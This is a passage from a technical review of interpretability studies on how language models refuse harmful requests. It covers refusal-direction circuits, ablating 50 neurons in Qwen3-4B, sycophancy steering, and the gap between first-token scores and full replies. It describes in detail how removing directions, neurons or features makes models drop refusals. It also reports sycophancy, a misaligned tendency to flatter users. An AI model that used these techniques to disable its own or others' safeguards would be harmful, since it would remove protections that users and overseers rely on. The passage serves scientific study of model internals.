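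Different second runs would also give different circuits. Suppose the clean run is a refusal to help with fraud. If the second run uses the same request with the refusal direction removed, the circuit will contain whatever produces or uses that direction. If it uses a harmless question about banking, the circuit may also include components that detect fraud. If it uses a request for a picture, which the model also refuses, the circuit may contain only what distinguishes the two reasons for refusing.

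Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using pairs of prompts that differ in one narrow respect when finding out what each component does, and a wide range of inputs that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle when confirming a finished circuit. Removing one direction from the model's activations on harmful requests is a narrow contrast by that standard.

In the same model, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering along that direction reduced a judge's sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, and a circuit of just 2,998 connections accounted for almost all of the effect.

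They then tried a natural contrast between an instruction to give sycophantic answers and a paired instruction to do the opposite. A circuit of 9,776 connections kept only 16.9% of the difference between the two runs, while one of about 100,000 kept 76.8%.

They also ran the model on the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of its residual stream with values from the paired run. The table shows what share of the difference in the model's preference for sycophantic answers each replacement removed.

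| Replaced at layer 20 | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|
| The coordinate along the sycophancy direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 80.8% |

A direction that controls sycophancy very well therefore explains less than a third of what happens when an ordinary instruction changes it.

This 29.7% is the coordinate's share of a natural difference between two instructions, whereas the 94.2% for refusal is the recovery after the experimenters had damaged the connections that supply the refusal coordinate. The paper doesn't report the first kind of test for refusal, so the two figures don't show that refusal is much simpler.

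*Beyond Shallow Alignment* uses a natural contrast for refusal, with 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. It compared chat models that its researchers had trained from the same base models by different methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, one attention head had the largest effect after training on example replies, and it worked against refusal. When the examples also explained why a request was safe or harmful, an MLP in the last layer dominated and promoted refusal. Training on preferences between replies spread the effect over many MLPs. The circuit therefore depends on how the developers trained the model, even when the contrast is fixed.

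The circuit found also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani searched for circuits of heads and MLPs with both EAP-IG and relevance patching. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Both refusal studies use EAP-IG, which scores each connection separately. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) warns that ranking components by their individual effects can miss mechanisms that appear only when an experimenter changes several components together. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu accordingly describe their result as one high-scoring circuit, not the only one.

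### Steering may take a different route

A transmission circuit shows how a steered refusal or non-refusal reaches the output, but the model might produce its ordinary refusals in another way.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found evidence of such a gap on two simpler tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English words into Spanish. They gave a model scrambled examples that didn't show which task to do, then compared ways of restoring the right answer. As a reference, they copied the last token's activations from a run with correct examples, at one layer and all later layers.

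Copying the natural activation at that one layer produced less than 2% of the reference effect. Steering vectors at the same layer produced 54% in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model, but they were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the natural change there. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to natural size, the effect again fell below 2%. The larger vectors worked without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer.

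This objection is weaker when applied to the refusal experiments. Shih and colleagues changed one token at one layer, so they could have missed a natural state spread over several tokens. Refusal vectors are also closer to natural size. The main vector Cheng and colleagues used is a difference between two averages, applied at its original strength. But they added it at every token, including ones where harmful and harmless requests may not normally differ by that amount.

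Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a changing state, such as a position on a small map, and then edited its internal record of the current state. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit had not just pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

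Refusal has no equally clear rule for what should happen next, but an experimenter could look for consequences other than refusal. For example, if a direction represents harm, adding it should also change the model's answer when it is asked only to rate how dangerous a request is.

### Does removing the refusal direction assume the answer?

Defining the corrupted run by the refusal direction is somewhat circular. The experimenters remove the direction, choose connections that help rebuild it, and find that rebuilding it brings refusal back. They already knew that removing the direction stops most refusals, so restoring it was likely to reverse that effect.

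However, some of the results were not guaranteed. If the coordinate had depended on tens of thousands of connections, 1% of them would not have restored refusal. If corrupting the 3,000 connections had disturbed the residual stream in other ways that matter for refusal, restoring one coordinate would have recovered much less than 94.2%.

The test assumes that refusal runs through this direction. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score exceeds 5. The refusal direction contributes 6 and a separate mechanism contributes 3, for a total of 9. Removing the direction leaves 3, so the model complies. A circuit that rebuilds the direction brings the score back to 9, and F is (9 − 3) / (9 − 3) = 1. The separate mechanism supplies a third of the score, but it is active in both runs, so leaving it out of the circuit does not lower F.

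Other kinds of refusal suggest that such mechanisms exist. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. For these requests, a model would still refuse much of the time in a corrupted run that lacks only the safety direction, and a circuit found using that run would leave out part of what causes the refusal.

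Setting the coordinate to zero is also an arbitrary choice, since harmless requests may have a different value. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared deletion with replacement in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using several harm-related directions at one layer. After deletion, the models gave harmful content in reply to 0% and 34% of 32 harmful requests. When the deleted values were replaced with averages from harmless requests, the rates were 88% and 91%. Removing the harmful signal can therefore have quite a different effect from replacing it with a harmless one. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used zero for refusal but values from a matched run for sycophancy.

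A good check would be to find a circuit with one kind of corrupted run and test it with another. For refusal, researchers could take the circuit found by removing the direction, then replace the activations of everything outside it with activations from paired harmless requests. Neither of the two studies did this. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) did something similar in a protein language model and found that different kinds of altered input led to the same core components. The choice of input mostly changed how many additional components the circuit included. If refusal behaved the same way, the circularity would matter much less, but the sycophancy circuits suggest that a natural contrast could require a far larger circuit.

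## Fifty neurons in one model put through every test

Liu and colleagues, whose first-token score appeared earlier, tested a set of 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B with ablation, patching and restoration. The neurons passed all three tests. But in full replies to harmful requests, the ablated model rarely complied and mostly declined in different words.

### Choosing the neurons

Their score, *F*, is the average logit of refusal tokens such as "I" and "Sorry" minus the average logit of compliance tokens such as "Sure" and "Here".

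To rank the neurons, Liu and colleagues ran the model on 16 harmful requests and on a slightly altered version of each, which lowers the score. For each neuron *n*, they computed:

*I*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) × Δ*a*(*n*)

Here Δ*a* is the change in the neuron's activation between the two versions, and *c* is how much each unit of activation adds to *F* if the neuron's output goes straight to the logits. For a neuron with a *c* of 0.2 whose activation falls from 6 to 1, the product is 0.2 × (−5) = −1, so it accounts for about one point of the fall in the score. The product is large only if the neuron both reacts to the alteration and can affect the first word.

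The top 50 neurons are 0.014% of the model's 350,208, and most are in the last fifth of the layers. The late layers probably dominate partly because the formula leaves out any effect a neuron has by activating later neurons. Ranking neurons by their direct effects on the logits of "I" and "Sorry" seems more likely to find neurons that help produce those words than neurons that detect harm.

### Ablation, patching and restoration

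| Test | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The 50 neurons set to zero on harmful requests | Score fell by 64% |
| Control | 50 random neurons in the same layers set to zero | Score rose by 0.2% |
| Control | 50 random neurons in early layers set to zero | Score fell by 0.7% |
| Patching | Activations from harmful requests copied into runs on harmless ones | 89.5% of the gap explained, 6 of 6 requests refused |
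| Restoration | Original activations copied into runs on the altered requests | 107.7% of the score's fall recovered |

The ablation result held up on 200 new harmful requests, where the score fell by 56.6%. Smaller sets of neurons were less dependable. Ablating the top ten neurons lowered the score by 56.2% in one comparison but by only 1.8% on the 200 new requests.

Restoration is a form of denoising. The altered request lowers the refusal score. The experimenter then resets the 50 neurons to the activations they had on the original request and changes nothing else. If the score returns to its original level, the neurons can account for the whole effect of the alteration. The earlier recovery formula applies, with the run on the altered request as the starting point.

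Recovery can exceed 100% because the alteration also changes components that work against refusal. The contributions below are invented, and in each run they add up to the score.

| Components | Original request | Altered request | Altered request, 50 neurons restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 neurons | 8.00 | 1.54 | 8.00 |
| Others that promote refusal | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Others that oppose refusal | −4.00 | −1.54 | −1.54 |
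| Score | 10.00 | 4.00 | 10.46 |

Recovery is (10.46 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 107.7%. It exceeds 100% because the 50 neurons regain their full strength while the opposing components remain weakened by the alteration.

Liu and colleagues interpret their 107.7% as slight overcompensation, consistent with a nearly complete account. In this example, however, other components that promote refusal also lost 2 points, a third of the total fall, and the restoration score does not reflect this loss. Heimersheim and Nanda write that an experimenter can find only half of the components that help, leave out all those that hinder, and still seem to have recovered everything. They describe this as an unsolved problem.

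Liu and colleagues' selection method also favoured a high restoration score, because they picked the neurons whose changes under the alteration should affect the score most and then reversed those changes. They report random controls for ablation but not for patching or restoration.

The 64% and the 107.7% are consistent because ablation removes part of the whole score, while restoration reverses only the part that the alteration removed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this more generally. A patch's effect depends on how much the component differs between the two runs, while an ablation's effect depends on what the component contributes in the run where it is ablated. Neither quantity sets a limit on the other without further assumptions.

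### What the ablated model wrote

Liu and colleagues then had the model reply to 520 harmful requests with the 50 neurons ablated. The format of the reply changed for 80% of the requests, mainly in three ways.

| Change from the usual refusal | Replies | Share of all 520 |
|---|---|---|
| To a warning about harm | 296 | 57% |
| To an unclear reply | 96 | 18% |
| To compliance, with a disclaimer | 3 | 0.6% |

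The replies to a request about hacking show the most common change. The intact model replied, "I'm unable to assist with that request", and added that hacking into someone's computer is illegal and unethical. The ablated model left out the first sentence but kept the second. Seven replies about suicide instead became firmer, changing from "I am unable to" to "I cannot".

Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses. The 57% supports this conclusion, but the unclear replies make it less certain. In some of them, the model began the article or story the user had asked for. If all 96 unclear replies counted as compliance, the compliance rate would be 19% instead of 0.6%. But in one of the three replies labelled as compliance, the model calls the request illegal and unethical, and the excerpt in the paper gives no instructions.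 The compliance rate therefore depends on how strictly one reads the replies, though on any reading the model withheld what the user wanted at least four times out of five.

Elsewhere, the paper reports that the same ablation changed 12 of 14 refusals to compliance, in replies of up to 60 tokens. That is hard to reconcile with 3 out of 520, unless any reply without the usual refusal counted as compliance in the smaller test.

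### How the first-token score misled

A 64% fall leaves the score positive; a score of 10, for example, would fall to 3.6. A positive score is supposed to mean that the model will open with a refusal. This rule nearly always held in intact models, but it fails here because the ablated model often starts with a word from neither group. The next table uses invented logits, with one word for each group.

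| Possible first word | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| "I" (refusal) | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| "Sure" (compliance) | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| "Hacking" (in neither group) | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Score | 10.0 | 3.6 |

The intact model outputs "I", while the ablated model outputs "Hacking", which begins a warning. The score fell by 64% because "I" became less likely, not because the model became much more likely to comply.

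The other two tests don't correct the mistake, because they use the same score. The neurons might only produce the opening of a refusal, or they might determine whether the model helps.

| Test | If they write the opening | If they make the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate on a harmful request, check the score | Falls | Falls |
| Patch into a harmless request, check the score | Rises | Rises |
| Restore on an altered request, check the score | Recovers | Recovers |
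| Ablate on a harmful request, read the reply | Declines in other words | Complies |

Only the last test separates the hypotheses. Reading the replies to the patched harmless requests wouldn't be enough because, as with the question about yoga, the opening alone could lead to a refusal. The six refusals that Liu and colleagues obtained are therefore compatible with both hypotheses. They do show that the opening can affect whether a user gets help, so "only wording" would understate what the neurons can do. (Six out of six is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate goes down to 54%.)

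But the opening doesn't always determine the rest of the reply. Liu and colleagues ablated ten neurons that help a smaller Qwen model resist false claims, then asked the model to confirm that the capital of France is London. It began with "Yes, that is correct", which a first-token score would count as agreement, but then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris the capital of France.

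Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured the same kind of gap on factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly. Adding a vector just before the reply made all 30 replies open like the model's usual admissions of ignorance, with phrases such as "As of". A judge model classified only 30% of the full replies as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Supplying the opening words without changing the model's activations produced about the same refusal rate, so the vector seems to have controlled little beyond the first word. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a very large vector produced refusal openings every time and full refusals 87% of the time, so the link between the two varies with the model and the size of the vector.

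Even without any intervention, the probability of a refusal opening can be a mediocre guide to whether a model will refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared the probability of "I can't" in Llama 3.2 3B with labelled replies to 11,000 prompts. About 88% of the refusals began with those words. But when a refused prompt was paired with an answered one, the refused prompt had the higher probability only about 76% of the time, where chance is 50%.

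### Changing the wording while the refusal stays

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar split between wording and decision in Gemma 2 9B. They studied refusals of harmful requests and of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) contains. When they ablated 250 sparse autoencoder features associated with refusing questions about the model, refusals fell from 100% to 35%, as measured by a phrase classifier. But average compliance, rated from 0 to 5 by a judge model, rose by only 0.20, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Many formal refusals had become evasive answers that disclosed no more than before.

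They also took a direction computed from harmful requests and added it to the model's activations on questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave at most 2.16. This is useful evidence because the wording changed while the decision stayed nearly constant, and experimenters usually aim for the reverse.

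In Gemma, some ablations changed more than wording. Ablating the features for harmful requests raised the compliance rating on those requests by 0.85, with an interval that excludes zero. At a later layer, the same kind of ablation turned "I cannot" into third-person warnings, much like the change in Qwen3-4B. However, the ablation experiments used only 10 to 20 test prompts per category.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) suggests that recognizing harm may be another separate step. Ablating neurons that turn a decision into "I'm unable to" could leave that recognition intact, which would explain why Qwen3-4B still warned users.

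### Differences between model families

The effect of ablation varied widely across the 13 models that Liu and colleagues studied. The table shows how far the refusal score fell in five of them after the researchers ablated 50 neurons, chosen by their own ranking or by integrated gradients.

| Model | Their ranking | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 63% |
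| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 43% |

In a separate comparison, the fall was 39% in both Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, and zero in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4. Part of the difference between Qwen and Llama comes from the ranking method, which did worse than integrated gradients on both Llama models.

Liu and colleagues explain the rest by how much of the refusal signal is already in the residual stream before the last layer's MLP adds to it. They divide what that MLP adds to the score by what the residual stream already carries. A high ratio means that neurons are still supplying much of the signal late in the model, where ablation can remove it. The ratio explains 81% of the variation in the effect of ablation on refusal, but there are large exceptions. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B had the same 39% fall in refusal, although their ratios were 0.62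 and 0.20.

Gemma 2 normalises the output of each MLP as well as the input, and they think this additional step protects refusal from the loss of a few neurons. They add that attention may cancel the neurons' contribution before it reaches the output.

Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because it applies to every neuron in the model, and ablation still had an effect on another behaviour. When Liu and colleagues ablated 200 neurons in Gemma 2 9B that they had chosen for sycophancy, the sycophancy score fell by 58%. They may also have ablated the wrong neurons for refusal. Their formula for *c* ignores the additional normalisation, and they acknowledge that it wrongly selects early-layer neurons in models built this way. Khindkar and Povarova lowered refusals of harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B from 100% to 55% by ablating features, so the model does have components that matter for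 refusal, and the zero result applies only to the neurons that Liu and colleagues selected.

The first token may also be the wrong place to look in some models. When Liu and colleagues repeated the ranking at later tokens of a refusal, the lists for different positions shared only 1 to 5 of their 50 neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the first-token list produced what they count as compliance on none of 16 requests, while ablating the list for one later token did so on 14. This count has the same weakness as the 12 out of 14 in Qwen, but it suggests that refusal in Llama isn't determined by the first word.

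### Redundant refusal features

The 50 neurons might also take part in the decision without being necessary for it, because other components take over when these neurons are ablated. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report evidence of such backups in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

For each of 861 harmful requests, they looked for sparse autoencoder features whose ablation would make the model comply. They started with features close to the refusal direction and discarded those that hardly affected the probability of "I" as the first token. This left 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma.

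The researchers then noticed that 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on the requests for which they had been selected. Setting an inactive feature to zero should have no effect, but leaving these features out of the ablation reduced the number of requests on which it succeeded from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They attribute this to the inactive features becoming active when the others are ablated. A search that considered only features active in the intact model would have missed them.

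Random damage is unlikely to have caused the compliance, because ablating an equal number of random active features made Llama comply with none of the requests and Gemma with five.

The evidence that the silent features are backups for refusal in particular is weaker. In Llama, 74% of them became active on template tokens after the ablation, almost always on the marker that opens the text. The model processes that marker without access to any later word, so a feature active there can't carry information about whether the request is harmful. It may be responding to the ablation itself. Raising these features on harmless requests made Llama repeat the word "no" but not clearly refuse. In Gemma, the same test made the model call meditation harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it, which is better evidence of a link to refusal.

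Liu and colleagues tested for interactions among the neurons they studied. For pairs from the top 15, the effect of ablating both neurons was, on average, within about 2% of the sum of their separate effects. That makes it unlikely that these neurons back one another up, but it can't rule out backups elsewhere in the model. The test also used the first-token score again.

They also report that the warnings persisted after they ablated 500 neurons, and they attribute the warnings to knowledge the model learned before chat training. But they had ranked all 500 by their effect on refusal openings, so the neurons added further down the list may have nothing to do with warnings. A better test would start from the model with 50 neurons ablated, search for components that make it give warnings, and ablate those too.

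### Measuring the substance of the reply

Prakash and colleagues used the first token to narrow down their features and a classifier of harmful content to decide whether an ablation had worked. Using both makes sense because a first-token score takes little enough compute for a search over thousands of components, while determining whether the model refuses requires the full reply.

Each reply needs at least three separate labels: whether it contains a refusal phrase, whether it gives the user what they asked for, and whether the text is usable. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, a measure of format changed for 80% of requests, while a measure of compliance changed for between 0.6% and 19%. Herring and colleagues found that refusals fell much more than judged harmfulness rose, especially in Llama models, which points to the same problem.

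The third label matters most when the ablation is large. With 1,000 neurons ablated, Llama 3.2 3B no longer refused any of the 12 requests it had refused before, but about half of its replies were degraded. Counting all 12 as compliance would confuse damage to the model with a switch from refusing to complying.

The judge should also read full replies in the patching and restoration tests. For patching, it should check whether the model refuses harmless requests or only opens with an apology and then answers. For restoration, it should compare the model's replies in three cases: the original request, the altered request, and the altered request with the neurons restored. If the model refuses in all three cases, the alteration changed only the wording of the refusal, so restoring the neurons can't show that they control the decision to refuse.
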